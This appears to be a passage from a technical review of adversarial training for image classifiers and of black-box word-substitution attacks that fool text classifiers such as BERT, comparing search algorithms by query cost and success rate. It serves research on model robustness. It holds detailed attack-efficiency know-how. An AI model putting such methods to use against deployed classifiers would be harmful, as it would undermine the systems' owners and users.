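Most of the speed-up came from general speed improvements and a shorter training schedule, not from the single-step attack. Together they cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes with the original code to 17.5 minutes on the same hardware, a factor of 284. Replacing the seven attack steps with one made training another 2.8 times faster. Seven-step PGD also gave a more robust model when it trained for longer, reaching 50.7% accuracy under attack after 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% after 12 minutes for the single-step method. On ImageNet with ε = 2, single-step training reached 43% accuracy under attack in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach the same accuracy.

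In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues saved the changes an attack made to each image and started the next epoch's attack from them. With one PGD step per epoch, each step builds on all the earlier ones. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the accumulated changes raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack. Training took about 2 hours instead of 33 and gave a similarly robust model.

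This works even though stored adversarial examples become outdated, because the weights change little between neighbouring epochs and every example gets a new step against the current model. Training code usually shifts and flips images at random, so Zheng and colleagues reversed these operations before saving the perturbations. They also discarded the stored perturbations at regular intervals and started again, because the weights change rapidly early in training.

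The method needs memory for every image, a drawback that *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also points out. At one byte per value, the stored changes take up about 150 MB for CIFAR-10, but about 190 GB for ImageNet at a typical resolution of 224 × 224 pixels.

Multi-step PGD remains the standard method despite the three shortcuts. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses ten steps for its comparison models on small images. At larger scale, researchers take fewer steps. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three on ImageNet, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) uses two to fine-tune a vision-language model built on a 20-billion-parameter language model. Free training also remains in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) argues for saving computation by attacking only some of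 the images. Researchers also still study single-step training, and much of that work addresses the failure that Wong and colleagues discovered.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained against a single-step attack can lose all its robustness within one epoch, while its accuracy under the training attack rises. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have seen a great improvement.

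Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a change in the gradients. FGSM assumes that the gradient at the starting point also holds further away. To test this, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The single step no longer led to images with a high loss, although such images still existed nearby.

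*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained against FGSM steps of size 8 until it collapsed, then attacked with steps of other sizes. The model usually withstood a step of size 6, but a step of size 2 often fooled it. It had learned to classify correctly at the end point of the training attack, but not at points along the way. PGD finds these mistakes because it takes small steps.

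Wong and colleagues thought that random starts prevented the collapse by making the adversarial examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting ten-step PGD to images in which every value had changed by exactly +8 or −8. The resulting model was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.6% and 50.5%), so a strong attack does not need that variety. They argued that a random start helps mainly because it makes the total change smaller on average. Shortening the FGSM step from 8 to 7 without a random start worked about as well as using one, with 45.4% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.6%. Both models used early stopping, which ends training before a collapse.

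A random start also only raises the limit at which single-step training fails. In their experiments, the largest limit at which it worked rose from 6 to 9, and at 10 the model's accuracy under PGD was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD training failed too, at higher limits.

There are several remedies:

- **Stop in time.** Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch during training and stopped when accuracy dropped. This rescued an FGSM model from 0% to 38.9% under attack, but its clean accuracy was only 71%, compared with 85% for a full run.
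- **Keep the gradients aligned.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32, but training took three times as long as with plain FGSM. An epoch therefore costs about six times as much as normal, not far below the eight times for seven-step PGD.
- **Vary the step size.** Teymourian and colleagues choose a random step size for each pixel value and reduce the maximum when the loss becomes strongly curved. They measure the curvature by comparing two gradients that training computes anyway, so the check is nearly free. In one run the measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

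The success of varied step sizes may be compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that variety is unnecessary, because they tested ten-step PGD. A single-step attack may need variety to reach mistakes that PGD finds by moving gradually. Random step sizes are also smaller on average than the maximum, so variety and smaller steps may each explain part of the success.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing model forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training attack to a backdoor trigger, a pattern the model learns to recognise. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse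 to drift in the weights.

The risk also reduces how much computation single-step training saves in practice. Teymourian and colleagues note that many single-step methods need careful tuning for each dataset and model. An epoch of single-step training takes about a quarter as much computation as an epoch of seven-step PGD training, so four full tuning runs take about as much as one PGD run with the same number of epochs.

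### How strong the training attack must be

More attack steps help, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Zheng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models against PGD with different numbers of steps and tested them all with 20 steps:

| Steps in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 41.4% | 785 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 43.6% | 1,140 |
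| 10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |

Going from one step to three added 19 percentage points and took 350 extra minutes, while going from five to ten took 887 extra minutes and added 3.5 points. How strong the training attack must be also depends on the perturbation limit, ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared worked almost equally well on CIFAR-10 up to ε = 6. At ε = 16, single-step training with a random start reached only 22% accuracy under attack, even with early stopping, while ten-step PGD reached 31%.

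Attacks can also be too strong for the model. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image, although normal training produced accurate classifiers. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes starting with weaker attacks, on the grounds that closely approximating the worst image matters more late in training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) stops PGD soon after the model's answer becomes wrong instead of always running every step. This produces milder adversarial examples and can preserve more clean accuracy while keeping the model robust. It also saves passes, especially early in training, when a step or two is often enough.

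This is compatible with the collapse of single-step training. PGD that stops early has still found an image that the model misclassifies. After catastrophic overfitting, FGSM mostly returns images that the model classifies correctly, so training on them corrects little. A training attack can therefore be much weaker than the worst case, as long as it keeps finding images that the model misclassifies.

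That principle may also apply to text, but PGD's efficient way of finding mistakes does not, because PGD depends on small steps and a word cannot change by a small amount. Sharing the backward pass, as free training does, could reduce the computation needed to rank a text's words, but testing the substitutes would still take queries.

Text also has no equivalent of ε. Limiting the number of changed words does not guarantee that the label stays correct, since one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Reuse across epochs is easier to adapt to text, since saved texts could serve as starting points in later epochs, as saved images do, but updating them would take new queries instead of a single gradient step.

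## How many queries the main text search algorithms make

To avoid such unequal comparisons, Yoo and colleagues tested five search algorithms on the same texts with the same permitted substitutes: greedy search, beam search, greedy search with word importance ranking, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation.

All five algorithms use the target model's output to score a candidate text x′:

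score(x′) = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct label

A higher score means the model is closer to a mistake, and each new score takes one query. Every search stops as soon as it finds a text that changes the predicted label. The searches differ in which candidates they test and how many they keep.

The number of queries depends mainly on W, the number of words in the text, and T, the number of permitted substitutes per word. The examples below use T = 10 and assume the search may change each word only once, as in the benchmark.

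### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search tests every permitted one-word change to the text and keeps the candidate with the highest score. It then repeats this step on that candidate, skipping words it has already changed, until the label changes or no words are left to change.

The first round takes W × T queries, the second (W − 1) × T, and so on. In the worst case the total is

T × (W + (W − 1) + … + 1) = T × W(W + 1)/2.

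This comes to 2,100 queries for a 20-word text and 113,250 for a 150-word text. The longer text has 7.5 times as many words but can take 54 times as many queries.

A successful search usually stops much earlier. If five changes are enough to fool the model on a 150-word text, greedy search makes 10 × (150 + 149 + 148 + 147 + 146) = 7,400 queries. The count is still high for five changes because each round tests every unchanged word again.

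Beam search keeps the b best candidates after each round instead of one, where b is the beam width. The next round tests every one-word change to each of them. Keeping more candidates can preserve a change that works well only in combination with another, but every round after the first takes up to b times as many queries. With a beam width of 8, the worst case is 15,400 queries for 20 words and 895,500 for 150.

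### Ranking the words first

Greedy search can avoid most of these queries by deciding in advance which words to attack. It first gives every word an importance score, then goes through the words in order of importance. For each word, it tests the T substitutes and keeps the best, without returning to earlier words.

TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how far the model's confidence falls when each one is deleted. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word also gets credit for the rise in confidence in the new label. This ranking takes W queries and the substitutions take at most W × T, so the worst case is

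W + W × T,

or 220 queries for 20 words and 1,650 for 150. If five changes are enough on the 150-word text, and they are the first five words in the ranking, the search makes 150 + 50 = 200 queries instead of 7,400.

The measured query counts grow roughly in line with text length, as the formula predicts. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of 20 words, 827 on Yelp reviews of 152 words and 4,403 on news articles of 885 words. The articles were 44 times as long as the film reviews and took 27 times as many queries.

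The ranking saves queries, but it can be wrong for two reasons. First, it is based on the original text, and a word's importance may change once its neighbours have changed. Second, deleting a word shows only how much the model relies on it. If none of the word's permitted substitutes changes the model's output, the search gains nothing by attacking that word first.

Yoo and colleagues tested four ways to rank the words, and added a random order to see whether ranking mattered at all:

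| Ranking | How it measures a word's importance | Queries for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Change in score when the word is removed | W |
| Unknown token | Change in score when a placeholder for an unknown word replaces it | W |
| PWWS | Change in score with the placeholder, multiplied by the best score from any substitute | W + W × T |
| Gradient | Size of the loss gradient for the word's vector | One forward and one backward pass |
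| Random | None | 0 |

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which addresses the second weakness by testing whether a word has a damaging substitute before ranking it. These tests take as many queries as the first round of ordinary greedy search, and PWWS then tests substitutes again as it works through the ranking. In the worst case, it makes W + 2 × W × T queries, which is 420 for 20 words and 3,150 for 150.

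Gradient ranking is not a black-box method, and the code of TextAttack, the library of Morris and colleagues, marks it accordingly.

For very long texts, TextAttack can also limit the ranking and the search to the first N words. This caps the number of queries, but the attack misses any weakness later in the text.

### Searches that keep a population

The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 altered copies of the text. To make each one, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and inserts the substitute with the highest score.

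The algorithm copies the best text unchanged into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with new texts. For each new text, it picks two parents, with high-scoring texts more likely to be chosen. It copies each word at random from one parent or the other, then changes one more word in the same way as before. The search ends when the best text fools the model or after 20 generations.

The number of queries does not depend on the length of the text, because the search tries substitutes for only one word of each text per generation. With T = 10 substitutes per word, 60 texts and 20 generations take about 60 × 20 × 10 = 12,000 queries. The original attack makes fewer, at most about 5,000, because a language model first cuts the list to the four substitutes that best fit the context.

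Alzantot and colleagues reported that a successful attack on a film review took an average of 43.5 seconds on one GPU. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) limited its genetic search to ten texts and ten generations for lack of computing power, and each example still took about 3.5 times as long as with greedy search. Researchers still use genetic search, for example in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

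Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocking birds, to text. Their search also keeps 60 altered texts for up to 20 rounds, and each starts as a copy of the original with one random substitution.

The search stores the best version of each text so far and the best version overall. In each round, a text can copy some words from its own best version, and then some from the overall best. Early in the search, the probability of the first step is about 80% and that of the second is about 20%. These probabilities gradually swap, so the texts change mostly independently at first and converge on the overall best version later.

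A text may then undergo a random change, called a mutation. Its probability is

1 − 2 × (share of words already changed),

or zero if this is negative. A text with a fifth of its words changed mutates with a probability of 60%, and one with half its words changed no longer mutates.

In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the search considers every permitted one-word change to a text before sampling one, so each of the 60 texts can take as many queries per round as greedy search does. The maximum is about 60 × 20 × W × T queries, which is 240,000 for a 20-word text and 1.8 million for a 150-word text.

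Zang and colleagues found that particle swarm optimisation beat the genetic algorithm when both had the same number of texts and rounds. Against BERT on short film reviews, with synonyms from a dictionary, it succeeded on 80.9% of texts, compared with 78.4% for the genetic algorithm and 64.6% for a greedy search with word ranking. But going by the formulas above, a round of particle swarm optimisation can take W times as many queries as one of the genetic algorithm, so it may have made more queries in the same number of rounds.

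The table compares the worst cases with ten substitutes per word. The figures for the last two searches are approximate.

| Search | Formula | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | W × T | 200 | 1,500 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W + W × T | 220 | 1,650 |
| Greedy, ranked by PWWS | W + 2 × W × T | 420 | 3,150 |
| Greedy | T × W(W + 1)/2 | 2,100 | 113,250 |
| Beam search, width 8 | W × T + 8 × T × W(W − 1)/2 | 15,400 | 895,500 |
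| Genetic algorithm | 60 × 20 × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | 60 × 20 × W × T | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

### The 2020 benchmark

A search reaches these limits only if it tests everything it is allowed to. To measure how many queries searches make in practice, Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, 500 short film reviews and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI.

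They ran every search in three fixed search spaces, which differ mainly in where the substitutes come from:

- **Word embeddings.** The substitutes are the words with the closest word vectors, using vectors adjusted to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart.
- **HowNet.** This database labels words with basic units of meaning, and words that share the same labels can replace each other.
- **WordNet.** This database lists synonyms.

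In all three spaces, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to pass a strict similarity check. The searches could not change common words such as "the". Yoo and colleagues also modified the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation so that any text made by combining two others had to pass the same checks. Without this change, these two algorithms could have searched a larger space than the other algorithms.

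The results cover 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three datasets and three search spaces, leaving out the three for the LSTM on SNLI. The next table shows the results for BERT with word-embedding substitutes and no limit on queries. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | SNLI |
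|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 20.6% (35) | 19.8% (7) |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 21.4% (95) | 20.1% (12) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 21.8% (175) | 20.1% (18) |
| Ranked by unknown token | 33.2% (187) | 17.8% (28) | 19.3% (22) |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 17.0% (29) | 18.5% (22) |
| Ranked by PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 21.0% (41) | 19.8% (26) |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 19.8% (14) | 18.8% (5) |
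| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 17.6% (12) | 18.3% (5) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 21.8% (516) | 20.0% (78) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 21.8% (2,413) | 20.1% (1,248) |

On Yelp reviews, beam search with a width of 8 made 29 times as many queries as deletion ranking and raised the success rate from 33.7% to 42.7%. Particle swarm optimisation made nearly four times as many queries as beam search and reached 47.2%. On the shorter texts, the success rates of the most thorough searches differed by less than a percentage point, although their query counts still differed greatly.

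The pattern was similar in the other combinations. In all 15, either particle swarm optimisation or beam search with a width of 8 had the highest success rate or tied for it. On average, particle swarm optimisation succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often than beam search and made 6.3 times as many queries. This average leaves out SNLI with word-embedding substitutes, where particle swarm optimisation made 69 times as many queries for the same success rate. Nearly all of its advantage in success rate came from Yelp reviews.

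The genetic algorithm made more queries than beam search with a width of 8 in 11 of the 15 combinations, but had a higher success rate in only one. Alzantot and colleagues had found that it succeeded on 97% of film reviews, compared with 52% for a simpler search that repeatedly changed a random word. That search was a weak alternative, and they did not test the genetic algorithm against beam search.

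PWWS also had little advantage over ordinary greedy search. It made more queries in 8 of the 15 combinations, and its success rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower on average. It was most useful on Yelp reviews, where it made far fewer queries than greedy search and usually succeeded a little more often than the rankings that made even fewer.

Beam search with a width of 8 raised the success rate over ordinary greedy search by only about two percentage points on average. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may nearly satisfy the diminishing-returns condition under which Lei and colleagues proved that greedy search works well. The counterexample described earlier shows that the condition does not always hold, but greedy search can still do well if violations are rare or small.

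The choice of substitutes affected the success rate more than the choice of search. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts with word embeddings, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. Random order reached 72.3% with HowNet, far above the best search with word embeddings.

Zang and colleagues counted an average of 13.9 substitutes per word from HowNet on film reviews, compared with about 3.5 each from a method based on word embeddings and one based on WordNet. In the sentence "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet has no synonym for "pie", whereas HowNet offers "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and dozens of other foods. Many of these substitutes change what the sentence describes, but not necessarily its correct sentiment label.

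More substitutes also mean more queries. On Yelp reviews, beam search with a width of 8 averaged 5,546 queries per successful attack with word embeddings and 19,810 with HowNet. For deletion ranking, the average rose only from 189 to 364.

### Success under a query budget

Yoo and colleagues also plotted attack success rate against query budget, because an average over successful attacks does not show how a search performs when it has to stop early. The budgets went up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review and 3,000 for each of the shorter texts.

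On both kinds of review, the searches that rank words first did best with small budgets. Ordinary greedy search and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation did worse than the others.

The formulas show why the curves cross. With 150 words and ten substitutes per word, ordinary greedy search makes 1,500 queries before it chooses its first change, while deletion ranking can finish its entire search in 1,650. Deletion ranking's curve is flat after that because it has no use for a larger budget. Greedy search can continue to a second and third change, testing the whole text again before each one, so it overtakes deletion ranking once the budget covers enough rounds. Beam search needs a still larger budget because its later rounds take several times as many queries.

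Searches that rank words by deletion or the unknown token must query the model once per word before they can test any substitutes. Gradient ranking and random order can start testing substitutes almost immediately, so they succeed more often when the query budget is very small. Deletion and the unknown token overtake random order at slightly larger budgets, which shows that the order in which words are tried matters. With no limit on queries, deletion and the unknown token also did at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations.

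Ranking the words accounts for most of the queries when few substitutes pass the checks. On Yelp reviews with word embeddings, the search averaged 189 queries with deletion ranking and 55 with gradient ranking. The difference of 134 is close to the number of words in a typical review.

SNLI was an exception, because ranking the words often did not save queries. With word embeddings, ordinary greedy search averaged seven queries per success, while deletion ranking averaged 22. The sentences are short and the strict checks left few permitted substitutes, so testing all of them took fewer queries than ranking the words first. HowNet offered more substitutes, and deletion ranking again made fewer queries than greedy search (47 compared with 77).

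Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, where it can reach a high success rate without becoming too slow. For texts longer than a few sentences, they recommend ranking the words first, or using beam search or particle swarm optimisation if speed doesn't matter.

This advice suits someone testing a finished model better than someone training one. On short film reviews with word embeddings, a beam width of 8 took five times as many queries as greedy search and raised the success rate from 20.6% to 21.8%. An evaluator may want that small gain, because each missed adversarial example makes the model look safer than it is. A developer who needs many adversarial examples could instead use the extra queries to attack more reviews.

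According to TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference*, there is no limit on queries per example by default, so developers who want a budget have to set one.

### Adversarial examples per million queries

For training, a useful measure is how many adversarial examples a developer can get from a fixed number of queries. For a budget of one million queries, dividing one million by the average number of queries per success gives an upper bound. With deletion ranking on Yelp reviews, the bound is about 5,300 examples (1,000,000 / 189). With particle swarm optimisation, it is about 49 (1,000,000 / 20,279).

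These are upper bounds because the benchmark's averages cover only successful attacks, and failed attacks also use queries. Yoo and colleagues do not report how many queries the failed searches made. The last column below gives a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the upper bound by the success rate, on the assumption that a failed search makes as many queries as a successful one.

| Search (BERT, Yelp, word embeddings) | Upper bound per million queries | Estimate with failures |
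|---|---|---|
| Ranked by gradient | 18,200 | 6,000 |
| Random order | 16,400 | 4,900 |
| Ranked by deletion | 5,300 | 1,800 |
| Greedy | 1,230 | 490 |
| Genetic algorithm | 196 | 74 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 180 | 77 |
| Particle swarm | 49 | 23 |

The estimates could be too high because failed searches usually take longer, or too low because a search can fail quickly on a text with few permitted substitutes.

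These differences can determine whether adversarial training is practical. Yoo and Qi's procedure needs 4,000 adversarial examples per epoch for film reviews. At the average query counts for Yelp and 10 milliseconds per query, the successful searches alone would take about 2.1 hours per epoch with deletion ranking and 9.4 days per epoch with particle swarm optimisation.

By this measure, random order does much better than deletion ranking because it skips the 150 or so ranking queries, but its examples are less useful because it changes more words. On Yelp reviews that every search had successfully attacked, random order changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking and 3.2% for beam search with a width of 8. In a 150-word review, that is about 12, 10 and 5 words. Each additional change could alter the review's meaning, in which case the developer may train the model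 on a wrong label.

Random order also succeeds less often, and the texts it misses are likely to be harder to attack. If the developer trains only on successful attacks, the training data will contain no adversarial versions of those texts. The gap in success rate was small with word embeddings but large with HowNet, where random order succeeded on 72.3% of Yelp reviews and deletion ranking on 91.9%.

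Yoo and colleagues did not train any models on their adversarial examples, so the benchmark cannot show whether a more thorough search produces better training data. Zang and colleagues provide some evidence. They retrained an LSTM-based classifier for short film reviews with 692 added adversarial examples, equal to 10% of the training set. They did this separately for three attacks: their own, which combines HowNet with particle swarm optimisation, the genetic attack, and a greedy attack with word ranking. They then attacked each retrained model.

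| Attack used for testing | Success rate before | Drop after training on genetic examples | Drop after training on greedy examples | Drop after training on particle swarm examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 67.7% | 2.6 points | 0.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Greedy with word ranking | 73.3% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Particle swarm | 93.8% | 1.1 points | none | 2.9 points |

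The particle swarm examples gave the largest drop against two of the three attacks, but all the drops were small. The three attacks also used different sources of substitutes, so the search algorithm may not explain the differences. More importantly, Zang and colleagues compared equal numbers of adversarial examples. At the rates in the benchmark, a developer could produce dozens of examples with deletion ranking for every one produced with particle swarm optimisation.

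Correct labels also seemed to matter. When Zang and colleagues checked the particle swarm examples by hand and trained only on 692 whose labels were still correct, the success rate of their own attack fell by 4.3 points instead of 2.9. A developer might gain more from stricter constraints than from a more thorough search, though this was a single experiment on one small model.

The benchmark uses query counts to represent running time, which can also be misleading. At the rates above, greedy search changes about five words of a 150-word Yelp review in five rounds. Deletion ranking changes about ten words and needs at least 11 rounds, including one for the ranking. On hardware that can run each round as a single batch, greedy search could finish sooner despite making four times as many queries.

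BERT and the LSTM are old and small by current standards, so the success rates and average query counts may not hold for newer models. The worst-case formulas still apply, because they depend only on the text, the permitted substitutes and the search settings.

The worst case also matters more as training makes the model more robust and more searches fail. In successful attacks on Yelp reviews, greedy search makes about four times as many queries as deletion ranking. When both run to their limits on a 150-word text with ten substitutes per word, greedy search makes 69 times as many. A search chosen for its speed against the untrained model could therefore become far too slow later in training, unless a query budget cuts the failed searches short.

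## Methods that cut the number of queries per example

A search that ranks words first uses queries both to find which words matter and to test substitutes for them. Later attacks use fewer queries for one or both of these steps. Some don't need to search the target model at all, because they reuse examples made on another model.

### Cheaper word ranking

PWWS gets a thorough ranking by testing every substitute for every word in advance. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, look for a similar ranking with fewer queries:

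1. A separate small network, trained on a different dataset, reads the text once and gives each word an attention score, which reflects how much that network relies on the word. This takes no queries to the target.
2. For each word, the attack writes one altered text per synonym, and a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers.
3. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts the altered texts into groups. It draws five random directions and records on which side of each one a text falls. Texts with the same five results form a group, and similar texts usually end up together.
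4. The attack queries the target on one random text from each group. The largest drop in confidence becomes the word's second score.
5. The attack multiplies the two scores, then works through the words from the highest product down, testing every synonym as usual.

If 30 synonyms fall into four groups, ranking that word takes four queries instead of 30.

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their method used 75% fewer queries on average than four earlier attacks when given the same substitutes and constraints as each one. Savings of more than 90% against the genetic attack and particle swarm optimisation raise that average. The saving was 62% to 74% against PWWS and only 12% to 39% against TextFooler, which already ranks each word with a single query. The success rate never fell by more than two percentage points.

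The attack was also faster, taking one hour on 500 Yelp reviews, compared with 2.5 hours for TextFooler and three for PWWS. Compared with PWWS, it cut time and queries by about the same proportion, even though it also runs a sentence encoder.

Another way to rank words is to delete several at once. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes a search that splits a text into parts, for example three, and queries the model with each part removed. The search then splits the part whose removal lowers confidence most, and repeats this until one word is left. In a 200-word review, it finds an influential word in about 15 queries, whereas deleting each word in turn takes 200. The paper's Hybrid Select stops splitting once a part is shorter than 10% of the text and tests its words one by one. A variant starts by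 removing whole sentences. Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts based on the text's length.

The main reported saving, about 26%, is relative to an earlier method that always splits in two. Compared with ordinary deletion ranking, the sentence variant reduced queries on IMDB reviews by 15%, from 425 to 362, when the target was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When the target was Llama 3, it made slightly more queries than deletion ranking (454 compared with 430).

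The saving is small because the attack usually has to change many words, and finding each one takes more queries. When Belde and colleagues limited the number of changes, splitting became much more useful. The table shows their results for three-way splitting on IMDB. The queries per adversarial example are the average queries per attempt divided by the success rate, so they include failed searches.

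| Words the attack may change | Deletion ranking: success | Queries per adversarial example | Three-way splitting: success | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 1,300 | 12% | 380 |
| 5 | 27% | 910 | 19% | 340 |
| 15 | 56% | 500 | 41% | 320 |
| No limit | 99% | 440 | 98% | 480 |

A developer who allows only a few changes, to keep the labels correct, could therefore get about three times as many adversarial examples from the same number of queries. It is less clear whether splitting saves time, because Belde and colleagues do not compare run times. Deletion ranking can send all its ranking queries in one batch, while splitting takes about five rounds to find each word.

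### Learning from earlier attacks

An attack on thousands of reviews meets the same words repeatedly, but most searches reuse nothing from earlier reviews. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a table of every replacement the attack has tried, together with the text's correct label and the resulting drop in the model's confidence. When a word first appears, the attack tries all its synonyms. When the word appears again, the attack ranks the synonyms by their average past drop and uses the one at the edge of the top 30% as a benchmark. It then tries only the synonyms that a statistical test finds more damaging than the benchmark. A word with 50 synonyms therefore takes at most 15 queries each time it reappears.

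BufferSearch made 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average when both used the same synonyms. Its advantage was larger under a tight query budget, where it found several times as many adversarial examples as TextFooler.

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, also use past queries to rank words. They fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts from the words in an altered text whether it fooled the target. Each word's weight in this model replaces its deletion score, so ranking a new text takes no queries. To test fewer synonyms, the attack records which replacement within a text lowered confidence most and the direction in which it moved the word vector. For the next word, it tests only the 30 of about 100 synonyms that lie closest to that direction. On IMDB, TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries. The new ranking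 alone reduced this to 430, the shorter synonym lists alone to 829, and both together to 404.

Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, collect the records before the attack begins. They run PWWS on 10,000 texts, mostly from the training set, and give each pair of words a score called the adversarial boosting preference:

preference = share of the word's occurrences that PWWS replaced with this synonym × average drop in confidence

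Suppose "wonderful" occurs 200 times in positive reviews, and PWWS replaces it with "wondrous" 50 times, lowering confidence by 0.3 on average. The score is (50/200) × 0.3 = 0.075.

To attack a new text, the search inserts the highest-scoring synonyms one at a time and queries the model after each. If it runs out of words, it tries random changes, favouring high-scoring pairs. Once it has fooled the model, it tries 20 times to restore original words. On short film reviews, the first stage alone fooled BERT 85.2% of the time with an average of three queries. The random changes raised this to 89.3% with 14 queries. The restoring stage brought the total to 25 queries but reduced the share of changed words from 16.0% to 11.9%. This may be worth the extra queries, because a text with fewer changed words is more likely to keep its correct label.

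These counts exclude the queries needed to build the table. On IMDB, PWWS averaged 4,681 queries per review and the new attack averaged 28. At that rate, attacking 10,000 reviews to build the table takes about 47 million queries, and the method saves queries overall only after attacking about 10,000 more reviews. For the 12,000 searches in Yoo and Qi's three epochs, the total would fall by about 16% if one table worked for all three. Rebuilding the table before every epoch would take more than twice as many queries as PWWS alone. A smaller sample would help, since Yu and colleagues found that success rises quickly with the first few thousand texts and slowly after that.

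The next table compares the five methods on IMDB reviews. The target is DistilBERT for Belde and colleagues and BERT for the others.

| Method | Baseline | Queries | Success rate | Words changed | Same substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and hashing (Maheshwary and colleagues) | PWWS | 1,584 → 563 | 97.5% → 96.4% | 5.2% → 7.5% | Yes |
| Sentence variant of Hybrid Select (Belde and colleagues) | Deletion ranking | 425 → 362 | 99% → 98% | 7% → 9% | Yes |
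| BufferSearch (Lv and colleagues) | TextFooler | 694 → 502 | 88% → 87% | 3.8% → 4.2% | Yes |
| Logistic regression (Li and Yang) | TextFooler | 1,134 → 404 | 85% → 85% | 6.1% → 6.1% | No |
| Boosting preference (Yu and colleagues) | PWWS | 4,681 → 28 | 100% → 99.9% | 2.6% → 3.0% | Unclear |

Success rates barely changed, but four of the five methods altered more words than their baselines. The query reductions are hard to compare across papers. PWWS averaged 1,584 queries against BERT on IMDB in one paper, 3,241 in Lv and colleagues' paper and 4,681 in a third, so the choice of baseline settings can triple the apparent reduction.

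### Examples made on another model

An attack can avoid searching against the target model by making adversarial examples on a different model and submitting them to the target. This works only if the two models make similar mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested it with PWWS on short film reviews. Examples made on BERT fooled BERT 88.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for those made on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and 22.8% for those made on an LSTM. Lv and colleagues found even less transfer on such reviews, where examples from an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy only from 90.4% to 84.5%. On IMDB, LSTM examples from Maheshwary and colleagues lowered accuracy more, from 88.0% to 67.7%.

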